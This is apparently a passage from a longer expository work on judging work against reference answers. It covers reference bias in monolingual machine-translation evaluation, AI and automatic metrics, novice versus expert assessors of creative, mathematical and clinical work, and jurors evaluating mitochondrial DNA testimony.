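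In monolingual evaluation, raters who don't know the language of the original text (the source) score a machine translation by comparing it with a professional's translation. Contests between translation systems have used such comparisons since at least 1994, according to *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016).

### Why researchers use raters who know one language

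Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, give several reasons for having raters compare a translation with a reference translation instead of the source. Far more people are qualified to compare two English texts than an English text with a Chinese one. Checking against the source is also slower and harder, which matters when a contest needs thousands of ratings. Bilingual raters vary in how well they know the source language, which could make their scores inconsistent. Crowd workers who saw both the source and a reference would probably ignore the source or use it only some of the time.

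In 2017 the annual contest WMT (Conference on Machine Translation) adopted a method called direct assessment. For translations into English, the rater sees the reference translation in grey and the machine translation in black below it. The rater moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the black text expresses the meaning of the grey text.

Suppose the company's telephone lease is in German and contains the sentence "Der Mieter muss die Geräte spätestens am 31. März zurückgeben." The manager knows no German but has a professional's translation.

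| Translation | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Reference | The tenant must return the equipment no later than March 31. |
| Faithful, in other words | The lessee has until March 31 to give the devices back. |
| Wrong, but close to the reference | The tenant must return the equipment no earlier than March 31. |

The manager can see that the last translation turns a deadline into its opposite. A program that counted shared words would score it above the faithful translation, because it repeats 10 of the reference's 11 words and the faithful one repeats only 4. So a person who knows no German can judge these translations well by comparing their meanings with the reference's.

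But the manager may still wonder about "devices", because in English "equipment" might include chargers and cables, and "devices" probably wouldn't. A German speaker would know that "Geräte" can be translated either way. A manager who takes off a mark to be safe is showing reference bias.

### Four references for the same translations

Fomicheva and Specia tested for this bias by giving raters different references for the same machine translations. They used 100 sentences from Chinese news, each with English translations by four professional teams. Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or researchers with language-related degrees, worked in four groups of five. Each group saw a different set of references but not the Chinese source. Five other raters, who knew Chinese, saw the source but no reference. All 25 people rated how much of the meaning each machine translation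 had kept, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

The machine translations were identical in all four reference groups, but their average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, a range of 0.76 points.

In one case the machine had written "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference | Average score for the machine translation |
| --- | --- |
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |
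| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |

The Chinese literally means that all of this is beyond your control. The last reference is weaker, meaning only that some things are not up to you. A rater who trusted it had good reason to mark the machine's translation down, so some of the apparent bias may have come from raters correctly following a loose reference.

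Agreement between raters was low in every group. Cohen's kappa was 0.197 for pairs of raters with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references and 0.190 for the raters who saw the Chinese. The researchers picked the sentences whose four references differed most in similarity to the machine translation, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues found errors in the analysis of agreement. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing pairs of raters and recalculating the average kappa. They drew only 20 pairs each time instead of as many as the full sample contained, drew them without replacement, and repeated this too few times. Their "99%" intervals also covered much less than 99% of the results. After correction, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped,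 so the difference in kappa could be due to chance.

They also argued that the gap in average scores might only reflect some raters being harsher than others. In one group, two raters with the same references gave average scores 0.97 points apart, more than the 0.76-point gap between the groups.

This second objection is weaker, because the average of five people's scores varies less than one person's score. The gaps between the harshest and most lenient rater in the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. Gaps of this size imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 between individuals, and so about 0.33/√5 = 0.15 between group averages. Four such averages would typically span about 0.3 points, but these spanned 0.76. This rough calculation assumes that the groups were otherwise alike, but it suggests that the references did shift the scores.

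The reply also included a new experiment. Professional translators, who saw the source but no reference, corrected the errors in each machine translation. Crowd workers then scored the original machine translation against an ordinary reference and, in a separate run, against the corrected version. The corrected version changed only what the machine got wrong, so workers comparing against it had no reason to mark down wording that was unusual but correct. If reference bias were strong, many good translations would score well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference.

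This rarely happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for the same 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 sentences translated from English into Spanish. BLEU, a program that counts words and phrases shared with the ordinary reference, correlated with the scores against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

Two translations stood out for their unfairly low scores. In one case, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the English source was "A straightforward man", the machine wrote "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). The researchers considered both correct, but a rater who saw only the Spanish could not have known that.

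The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. If a reference lowers every score by the same amount, correlations don't change, so a reference could make raters harsher overall without much affecting which translations they prefer. That would be a serious problem when comparing scores based on different references, but a smaller one when raters judge every system against the same reference.

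Both studies also used old machine translations, from 2006 and 2013 collections. The Chinese ones were poor, and the bias matters more when the work is good, as with incomplete lists of answers.

### When machines came close to professionals

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. To avoid reference bias, they used bilingual crowd workers who saw the Chinese source but no reference translation, so a reference could not have caused any errors in the ratings.

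Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested whether raters' skill affects their rankings. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, all of whom knew Chinese, ranked a professional translation and two machine translations of 299 sentences. They all saw the source but no reference. The translators significantly preferred the human translation to the better machine translation. The researchers showed no significant preference between the two, although they made more comparisons. Agreement (kappa) was 0.254 among the translators and 0.13 among the researchers. Five raters is a small sample, but references cannot explain the difference between the groups.

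Professional translators could also miss errors when they saw too little of the text. When they judged accuracy one sentence at a time, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, not a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human by 52% to 37%. In one article, the machine translated the name of one event as the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

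#### A fluent translation with missing content

Läubli and colleagues also bought a second professional translation, which a native English speaker had checked for fluency. It read well, but a bilingual researcher found missing content in 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 34 in the machine translation and 22 in the first professional translation.

Native English editors judged the fluency of whole articles without seeing the Chinese originals, and preferred the human translation to the machine translation by 61% to 18%. Translators who could check accuracy against the Chinese preferred the human translation by only 50% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who cannot read the source can tell which translation reads better, but not what parts of the original meaning it has lost.

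A translation like this would also make a poor reference. One sentence in the original said that executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting with Apple. The professional left out "recently" and the machine kept it. If the professional's version were the reference, a monolingual rater would think the machine had added the word.

#### A parity claim based on a reference

At WMT 2019, several systems appeared to match a human at translating German news into English. The raters had compared each translation with a reference. Toral (2020) noticed in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* that the reference was a different human translation from the one competing against the machines. Measured by BLEU, the best machine translation was much more similar to the reference (35.9) than the competing human translation was (21.9).

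Toral had two professional translators and a native English speaker with advanced German rank all three translations against the German source, without treating either human version as the standard. The table shows how often each person preferred the first translation to the second, and how often the reverse. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
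| Competing human vs machine | 46% to 34% | 57% to 35% | 19% to 66% |
| Competing human vs reference | 49% to 35% | 56% to 37% | 30% to 40% |
| Reference vs machine | 39% to 40% | 42% to 46% | 22% to 59% |

The translators judged the competing human translation the best of the three and the reference no better than the machine translation. The contest had therefore used the weaker human translation as its standard, and raters may have marked the better one down for differing from it. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have played a role.

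But the non-translator saw no reference either and still preferred the machine to the competing human translation by more than three to one. Lack of translation skill could have produced the parity result without reference bias, and one person is too few to show how much each contributed. The contest also reported that a machine had matched humans at translating English into Russian, where its raters had worked from the source, but Toral's raters rejected that claim too.

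### Crowd workers and professionals

The best evidence for separating skill from the effect of a reference comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which collected new ratings of human and machine translations from WMT 2020. The table shows where different raters placed one human translation of 2,000 Chinese segments, most of them a sentence or slightly longer.

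| Raters | What they compared it with | Method | Rank of the human translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers (the contest) | Reference | 0–100 scale | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers | Source | 0–6 scale | 7th of 10 |
| Professional translators | Source | 0–6 scale | 2nd of 10 |
| Professional translators | Source | Marking every error | 2nd of 10 |

The professionals placed only one translation higher, the other human one, which the contest had used as its reference. When both groups saw the source and used the same 0–6 scale, crowd workers put this translation below most of the machine translations and professionals put it above all of them, so the difference probably came from the raters' skill. Crowd workers with a reference did no better than crowd workers with the source, so the reference did not make up for their lack of skill, though the scales and the workers differed too.

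The professionals who marked errors had to highlight each one and say how serious it was. Most minor errors added 1 point to a segment's score and most major ones added 5, so lower scores were better. The human translation averaged 3.62 points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine system. The contest's ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the ranking based on these scores. Many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) matched these professionals' judgments more closely than the contest's human raters did.

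Raters can also penalize unusual wording even without a reference to compare it with. Linguists had reworded one English-to-German human translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. The contest's raters, a mix of researchers and translators who saw the English source, placed it last of ten. Crowd workers with the source placed it 5th, and professionals placed it 3rd, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Some apparent reference bias may therefore be a more general dislike of free translation.

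Professionals are also an imperfect standard. In the Chinese-to-English test, the strictest of the six who marked errors gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they had similar workloads. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still reports low agreement between human raters who mark errors, and agreement varied a lot between languages and types of text.

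#### Professionals with neither source nor reference

Skilled raters can find many errors in a translation without seeing the original. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four professional translators to mark errors in Portuguese translations of English texts, first without the English and a week later with it. When the translators reviewed one system's translation at a time, they found an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it. The researchers later analysed all 333 errors and judged that 325 could be detected from the Portuguese alone.

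These raters knew English well, which would have helped them guess the original. When one system translated "guest" on a shopping site as "hóspede", a hotel guest, someone who knows English could work out what went wrong. The eight errors that needed the source included a "steep" mountain ridge that became an "incredible" one and a missing sentence saying that customers need an account to bid in an auction. Both translations read well. As systems become more fluent, more of their remaining errors may be like these, which a reference would reveal but blind judging would not.

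### The argument against leaving out the source

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal argued in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (August 2026) that no reference can replace the source. A translation is accurate if it keeps the meaning of the original, and a reference is only one person's version of that meaning. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a rater who sees only the reference will wrongly penalize a translation that keeps the ambiguity.

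The experiment tested automatic metrics instead of people. These metrics score a translation using its source and a reference translation. The researchers took 6,902 good translations covering 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. If a metric relies mainly on the source, its score should change more when the source is replaced than when the reference is.

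| Metric | Effect of a wrong reference compared with a wrong source | Examples where the wrong reference had the larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | 10.4 times as large | 99.5% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.5 times as large | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 1.3 times as large | 74.9% |

COMET's average score for these good translations fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. MetricX's scores depended more on the reference for translations into English, but about equally on the source and the reference for translations out of English.

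The test shows that a judge given the source may not rely on it. The AI judge that relied on a reference summary even though it also had the news article had the same weakness. The test doesn't show how often these metrics misjudge real translations, because an unrelated reference is a much cruder fault than a professional's odd choice of word.

Gain and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 judged translations slightly better with the reference alone (accuracy 0.891) than with both the reference and the source (0.876). They argue that this result doesn't justify dropping the source, because doing so would hide the model's weakness at comparing languages. One of their proposals is to have an AI judge assess the translation against the source before seeing the reference.

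Newer AI judges may not need the reference. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations in five languages against the source text. Adding a reference changed the correlation between its ratings and native speakers' ratings by less than 0.07, and did not consistently raise it. A judge that can read both languages well has less to gain from an expert's translation than the manager does.

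### When the reference is worse than the machine

A rater who sees the reference but not the original cannot reward a machine for improving on the reference, so monolingual evaluation assumes that the reference is better than the work under review. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, November 2026) tested this assumption using WMT's records. From 2022 to 2024, the contest had raters mark errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations, using the method Freitag and colleagues recommended.

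In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference ranked first. The reference came 2nd of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and 8th of 15 for English to Spanish. For English to German, two references came 6th and 9th of 19.

Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of the segments in a reference contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The two highest figures came from before 2024, when the range was 19% to 42%. The references seem to have lost their lead mainly because the machines improved, though this compares different language pairs. The result also covers only three pairs and the translations the contest bought. Toral's two human translations differed considerably in quality, so a better translator might still have beaten the machines.

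Kim and colleagues then planted errors in references and measured how automatic metrics reacted. They used 705 segments in each of three language pairs and seven kinds of error, including typos, added sentences and swapped names. The worst results came from swapped names. XCOMET-XXL scored the same translation higher with the faulty reference than with the clean one in 27% of cases, and MetricX-24-XXL did so in 23%. chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, did so in 98%, and its scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a few names shouldn't make a reference so much more similar to the translation, so the faulty references probably differed from the clean ones in other ways too.

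The researchers also looked at real errors, taking 288 segments that raters had found error-free in one English-to-German human translation and scoring them against the other human translation. The average chrF score was 59.9 where the other translation was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was not. A metric that uses no reference also scored the second set lower, so those segments were probably harder, and the faulty references may explain only part of the drop.

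Neither 2026 study tested people who cannot read the source. In *REBEAL*, native speakers of the target languages saw the English source with a clean and a faulty reference translation, in random order, and chose the better one. They preferred the clean version in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties. A monolingual rater has neither the source nor an alternative translation to compare with the faulty reference.

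## Novice assessors of student, creative and clinical work

People who rate translations can compare them with a reference translation of the same sentence. A poem, a school essay or a medical team's handling of an emergency usually has no such reference, because this kind of work can be good in many different ways. Novices who assess it may instead get marked examples, a structured form or a few hours of training.

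Many studies compare novices with experts, but that comparison alone can't show whether expert material helps novices. Testing that requires giving the material to only one of two similar groups of novices, which few studies have done.

### Novices without expert examples

Creativity researchers often ask several experts to rate each work independently and use their combined opinion as the measure of quality. Experts are expensive, so some researchers use novices instead. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 10 experts and 106 novices rated the creativity of 205 poems. The two groups' ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Novices came closer to experts on short stories by students, for which *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) found a correlation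 of 0.71.

If the ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.71 means that novices and experts would put about 75% of pairs of stories in the same order. For the poems, the figure would be about 56%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. This difference may be because most people read far more fiction than poetry. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed this research in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be poor judges of creativity, and that "quasi-experts", who have some experience of a field, may be a reasonable compromise.

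These studies have to treat the experts' opinion as correct. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using problems with known solutions. Teams of 5 to 21 people had answered the problems and explained their reasoning. The judges were 218 novices recruited online and six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning. They saw two explanations at a time, without the solution, and chose the better-reasoned one.

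When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices chose that team's explanation 62% of the time and experts 74%. The experts judged only nine of the 17 problems. On those nine, novices chose the more accurate team's explanation 66% of the time and experts 76%. The table shows six of the nine.

| Problem | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a visual pattern | 98% | 93% |
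| Criticizing an argument | 87% | 96% |
| Drawing conclusions from syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Identifying an object | 65% | 90% |
| Working out where and when a photo was taken | 60% | 65% |
| Updating a probability | 52% | 44% |

Expertise didn't help with the visual pattern, which nearly everyone judged correctly, or with the probability problem, where only 7% of the teams' answers were right and the experts did slightly worse than chance.

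### Comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, assessors choose the better of two pieces of work, without giving marks or needing a list of criteria. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at measuring them one at a time. For example, most of us would struggle to state the temperature of a room, but we can easily tell whether it is colder inside or outside.

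A statistical model, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, then turns the choices into a scale. It gives each script a score, and the chance that script A beats script B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A is one point ahead, it should win 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices, so two scripts can be placed on the same scale even if nobody has compared them directly.

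Comparative judgement can make inexperienced assessors much more consistent. Jones, in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, cites a study of secondary-school pupils who assessed one another's work. The average correlation between different assessors' results was −0.02 when they gave marks and 0.86 when they made comparisons.

#### Calculus scripts

In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) tested how much mathematical knowledge assessors need. First-year mathematics students had 15 minutes to describe the properties of an unusual function. The function equals 0 to the left of the vertical axis, x² in the upper right of the plane and −x in the lower right (question reproduced in *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics*, 2021).

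A good answer would identify the function's jump along the right half of the horizontal axis. The function's value is 1 just above the point (1, 0) and −1 just below it. There is no jump at the vertical axis, because x² and −x both shrink to 0 there. Someone who has never studied calculus may see two neat, confidently worded answers that put the jump in different places and have no idea which is right.

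The researchers analysed 168 scripts and compared three groups of assessors: 193 of the students themselves, 20 mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. The experts prepared by answering the question. The novices couldn't do that, so they practised by ranking three unmarked student answers, and they had no expert material.

The students agreed well with the experts. The novices were less consistent than either group, and their ranking matched the experts' less closely than the students' did. The researchers compared 1,217 judgements from each group, so the number of judgements does not explain the novices' worse results. However, the students favoured their own work. The software accidentally showed students their own script alongside someone else's 29 times, and they chose their own every time.

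#### What mathematicians mean by proof

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain in 40 words or fewer what mathematicians mean by proof. They typeset all 175 answers so that handwriting could not influence the assessors. A group of 29 research mathematicians and a group of 10 people who had not studied mathematics after age 16 then separately compared the answers.

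To measure consistency, the researchers repeatedly split each group in half and built a separate scale from each half's choices. The correlation between the halves was typically 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the others. The correlation between the two full groups' scales was 0.54.

We can use these figures to estimate how much adding non-mathematicians would help. A standard formula puts the reliability of the full group's scale at 2 × 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.81 for the mathematicians and 2 × 0.39 / 1.39 = 0.56 for the others. If the two groups' random errors are independent, the scale from an unlimited number of non-mathematicians would have a correlation of 0.54 / √0.56, or about 0.72, with the mathematicians' scale. Assessors who valued the same things as the mathematicians and made no random errors would reach √0.81, or 0.90. Even an unlimited number of non-mathematicians would therefore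 close only about half of the gap between 0.54 and 0.90. The rest comes from a difference in what the two groups value.

### The dispute over expert judges

*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) challenges the two usual arguments for the method. The first is that people are better at comparing pieces of work than at marking them. The second is that the results must be valid because they combine the views of experts, an idea the paper calls "intrinsic validity".

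Critics object that researchers rarely define an expert. Researchers also sometimes remove experts whose choices don't fit the others', which is hard to justify if the experts' collective opinion is the standard. And school pupils sometimes produce similar results, which is hard to square with the claim that expert judgment makes the results valid.

Jones and Inglis published their reply, *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), on a university blog because the journal does not publish responses to its articles. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a poor reason to change how exams work, but deny relying on it. Instead, they have compared the results of comparative judgement with those of standard tests, ordinary marking and earlier exam grades. They also point to the calculus and proof studies, in which people without mathematical training were unreliable and agreed only modestly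 with the experts.

Jones later added that pupils' results look good partly because researchers usually collect many more judgements from pupils than from experts. He accepts that removing experts who disagree weakens the case for comparative judgement. He also notes that advocates of the method, including himself, have written most of the research on it.

The reply is convincing about pupils, because they have usually studied the topic. Their agreement with experts shows only that some expertise may be enough, not that none is needed. But Kelly and colleagues are right that a scale can be consistent without measuring the right thing. If all the assessors prefer long answers, more comparisons will produce a very reliable ranking by length.

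### Clinical work and structured forms

In medicine, some novices have come close to experts, though they were usually students in the same field. In *Rating the quality of teamwork* (Freytag, Stroben and colleagues, 2019), six advanced medical students and six experts rated teams of final-year students in simulated emergencies. Seven teams each handled six cases. One novice and one expert watched each case and scored the team on 11 items, each from 0 to 4.

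The intraclass correlation between novices' and experts' total scores was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Novices gave significantly higher marks on four of the 11 items, and their overall ratings averaged 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.1 from the experts. Freytag and colleagues suggest that the novices, who were students, had lower standards for their peers, or that the experts had seen more of the harm that bad teamwork can cause.

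All the raters had the same training, in which they rated and discussed video examples, so it is impossible to tell how much the examples helped. After the training, the novices were less strict than the experts, even though a main purpose of such training is to give raters a common standard.

Experience made even less difference in a study of how patients walk. In *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments*, Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues (2005) had four students and four physical therapists with more than ten years' experience rate videos of 30 patients, and compared their ratings with the joint verdict of two leading experts. Average agreement was 0.49 for the students and 0.48 for the therapists.

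The task was well suited to novices. The form asked yes-or-no questions about visible movements, such as whether a patient swung one arm less than normal. Raters had a table of normal joint angles and could replay the videos in slow motion. Before each session they also watched a healthy person and a patient from outside the study. But the students matched the therapists partly because the therapists did not do especially well. None of the raters was very accurate, and the two experts, who had designed the form together, reached an agreement of only 0.54 when they worked separately.

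Both studies gave every rater a form, so neither shows how students would have done without one. They also provide little evidence about people with no medical knowledge, because a medical student who has worked in an emergency department has much more relevant knowledge than the social scientists who judged calculus.

### Novices who trained with expert ratings

A few studies tested the use of expert examples more directly. For *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, Dollinger and Shafran (2005) collected drawings from 200 university students. Five artists rated the drawings for creativity. Five psychologists did the same after looking at 16 examples that showed the range of drawings in an earlier study. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.91.

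This is close agreement, but there was no comparison group of psychologists who had not seen the examples, and such a group might have done almost as well. Averaging five people's ratings also removes much of their individual error, so one psychologist would probably match the artists less closely.

A 2014 experiment by Storme and colleagues, described in Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?*, compared trained novices with a control group. The trained group had a short lesson on the components of creativity, practised rating children's paintings from 1 to 7, and then learned how experts had rated the same paintings. The control group did an unrelated task with the paintings. The trained group's later ratings were closer to the experts', and more consistent when they rated the same paintings again four weeks later. Pacific Standard does not give the size of the improvement.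 The lesson, the practice or the experts' ratings could each have caused it.

*Effects of Training Novice Raters in Creativity* (2016), a conference poster, describes an experiment that separately varied how detailed the novices' rubrics were and whether they practised with feedback. Both more detailed rubrics and practice made ratings of quality more accurate, but neither improved ratings of originality. This would make sense if judging originality depends on knowing what other people have already done. A few examples can show novices what experts consider good, but can't give them a broad knowledge of the field.

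#### A randomized trial of training

The largest reported improvement comes from a very small trial. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four doctoral students in physical therapy to two kinds of training. The students then assessed 56 medical trials for flaws that could bias the results, such as patients dropping out.

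Two students received a one-hour lecture and optional reading. The other two received the same lecture, detailed instructions and ten practice articles, and an expert discussed their assessments with them after the fifth and tenth. Their training took about eight hours.

| Measure | Minimal training | Intensive training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
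| Agreement within each pair (weighted kappa) | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

The ranges cover the different flaws that the students looked for. Intensive training improved agreement with the experts on every flaw, though only two of the improvements were statistically significant. The largest improvement, 0.52 in kappa, was for missing patient data, the flaw on which the students with minimal training had done worst.

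Each group had only two students, so differences in ability could explain part of the result. The experts also used the same instructions as the intensively trained pair, much as human markers and AI judges often share an answer key, so some of the improvement may come from common rules for doubtful cases rather than better detection of flaws. Common rules help make different research teams' assessments comparable, but they aren't evidence that the assessments are right.

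#### Student teachers marking essays

Examples do not always bring novices' marks into line with experts'. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (Kim, 2026), 161 student teachers in Seoul watched a 97-minute video on marking that included examples of how to apply the rubric. They then marked a weak, a middling and a strong school essay, giving up to 10 marks for each of four criteria.

On average, the student teachers gave the weak essay 0.89 more marks per criterion than three experienced teachers did, and the middling essay 1.39 more, but they gave the strong essay 0.69 fewer. Over all four criteria, this reduced the gap between the weak and strong essays by about 6 marks out of 40. The student teachers may have been reluctant to use the ends of the scale, which marked examples should correct.

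The study had no group without the video, so the marks might have been even less accurate without it. It also used only one essay per level. The student teachers' writing ability had no significant overall effect on how accurately they marked. But all of them were competent adult writers, so this doesn't show that people who cannot write well could mark essays accurately.

#### Marked examples as fixed points

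Marked examples can also be useful without teaching the assessor anything. In one study that Jones describes, researchers added scripts from the boundaries between grades to the pile for comparative judgement, and assessors compared them with the other scripts as usual. A student whose script ranked above the boundary script for a grade earned that grade.

This puts the results on an established scale even if the assessors don't know where the grade boundaries are. But it does not improve their choices, so if they prefer the wrong scripts, the wrong students will finish above the boundary. Similarly, the AI markers that saw marked physics essays gave marks at about the right level but put the essays in the wrong order.

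### What novices notice

Novices can judge some features of a piece of work much more easily than others. Kim cites research in which inexperienced markers concentrated on grammar and mechanics at the expense of the argument. They were also more prone to the halo effect, in which judgment of one quality affects judgment of the others. For example, a marker may rate an essay's reasoning higher because the handwriting is neat.

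The results for the weak essay fit the first pattern. The student teachers' marks for language were only 0.39 too low on average, but their marks for focus, which included having a clear position and sticking to it, were 3.12 too high. They seem to have recognized the poor language but not the lack of a clear argument. A halo effect from the poor language would have lowered their marks for focus. Their written comments on this essay were mostly about grammar and word choice, while their comments on the better essays dealt more with structure and argument.

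Surface features can be useful clues to accuracy. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, the length of an explanation had a correlation of 0.27 with the accuracy of the answer it supported. How often novices chose an explanation correlated only slightly more strongly with accuracy, at 0.34, and the figure for experts was 0.41. Counting words would therefore have worked nearly as well as asking the novices, but it would stop working if writers knew about the method and padded their explanations.

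A statistical model of the novices' choices used only two features of the text: language that compared a case with averages or past examples, and phrases that add reasons, such as "in addition". The model of the experts' choices used eight features. The novices may have chosen explanations that sounded thorough, though this doesn't prove that they looked for these words.

Surface features can influence experts too. In *A CAT with caveats*, a study of graphic design, professional designers agreed more about creativity when the researchers told them to ignore technical execution. Jones and Inglis report that when experts compared primary-school pupils' written answers in mathematics, the pupils' numeracy and writing skill both predicted the results.

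*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) reviews research on whether such features affect trained examiners. In one experiment, Tom Bramley made pairs of chemistry scripts that differed in only one respect. Changing the quality of the written English had little effect. Blank and wrong answers both earned nothing under the mark scheme, but scripts with blank answers ranked about two marks below scripts with wrong ones, a difference that could have been due to chance.

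Older studies found that work in good handwriting got higher grades, but studies of highly trained British examiners with detailed mark schemes found no such effect. This suggests that training and clear criteria can help people ignore presentation. It is weaker evidence that marked examples would do the same, and none of the experiments with expert-rated examples measured whether novices paid less attention to surface features afterwards.

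### When novices agree with one another

Novices who rely on the same misleading clues will agree with one another and still be wrong. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, novices agreed on 71% of their choices but favoured the more accurate answer only 62% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two novices who were each right 62% of the time would have agreed on only about 53% of the choices (0.62² + 0.38²). Some pairs of explanations were easy for everyone, and others had equally accurate answers behind them, which would explain part of the difference. But on one problem about criticizing an argument, the novices chose the explanation with the less accurate answer 64% of the time.

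The untrained novices in Storme and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another about the children's paintings as much as the experts did, but their ratings did not match the experts'. The researchers concluded that the novices "seemed to agree on something else than the real creativity", though they couldn't tell what it was. Most of the novices were young women at university, so they may have had similar tastes. The experts might also have shared a taste, and there is no answer key for creativity against which to check either group's ratings.

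Training can produce the same kind of agreement. One item in da Costa and colleagues' trial was whether the people measuring patients' results knew which treatment each patient had received. The two intensively trained students agreed perfectly with each other on this item (kappa 1.00) but much less with the experts (kappa 0.41). Checking only whether the students agreed with each other would not have revealed this gap.

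## Juries and expert evidence

Jurors usually have less help than the judges in the earlier cases. They hear experts explain the science and often contradict one another, but they seldom have a trusted answer to the question they must decide. A court asks a jury whether a chemical caused a plaintiff's cancer only when the answer is disputed.

The testimony of a neutral expert appointed by the court is the closest thing a trial has to a reference answer. Some researchers also suggest giving jurors a tutorial on the science before they hear the evidence. A tutorial helps less directly because it explains the science without giving jurors an answer, just as a lesson on lease accounting would teach the manager the rule without supplying the $7,875 figure.

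### What jurors understand

Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, showed a videotaped mock trial to 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty. They deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The case was a bank robbery by a masked man. Police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt he threw away, and mitochondrial DNA from the hairs matched the defendant's.

Mitochondrial DNA comes from outside the cell's nucleus. People inherit it only from their mothers, so relatives in the same maternal line share it, and it identifies a person much less precisely than nuclear DNA does. The prosecution's expert testified that only 1 in 5,072 white men would match the hairs. A defence expert disputed that estimate.

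The jurors answered eight factual questions before and after deliberating.

| What jurors had to know | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear DNA is better at proving identity | 89% | 89% |
| Mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents | 84% | 89% |
| The sequence of base pairs (the units of DNA) matters | 84% | 83% |
| Mitochondria are not inside the nucleus | 70% | 67% |
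| The meaning of "heteroplasmy" | 68% | 69% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples | 59% | 67% |
| The test compares about 600 base pairs | 58% | 69% |
| The evidence is still relevant even though other people could match | 51% | 51% |

Deliberation raised the average score only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8. Most of the questions were true-or-false with a "don't know" option, and someone who guessed every time would get nearly four right. Jurors with more education, and those who had taken more science and mathematics courses, scored higher.

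Jurors could also draw a simple conclusion for themselves. The defendant mentioned a half-brother with the same father but a different mother. No expert or lawyer explained that this ruled out the half-brother as the source of the hairs, but 90% of jurors worked it out.

Jurors had more trouble when the two sides disagreed. Heteroplasmy means that some of a person's mitochondrial DNA differs slightly from the rest, so the FBI does not rule a man out if his DNA differs from the sample at only one position. The defence expert argued that the 1-in-5,072 estimate should therefore have included men who nearly matched. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had found it in the defendant. This was wrong, because the estimate depends on how many other men the test would fail to rule out.

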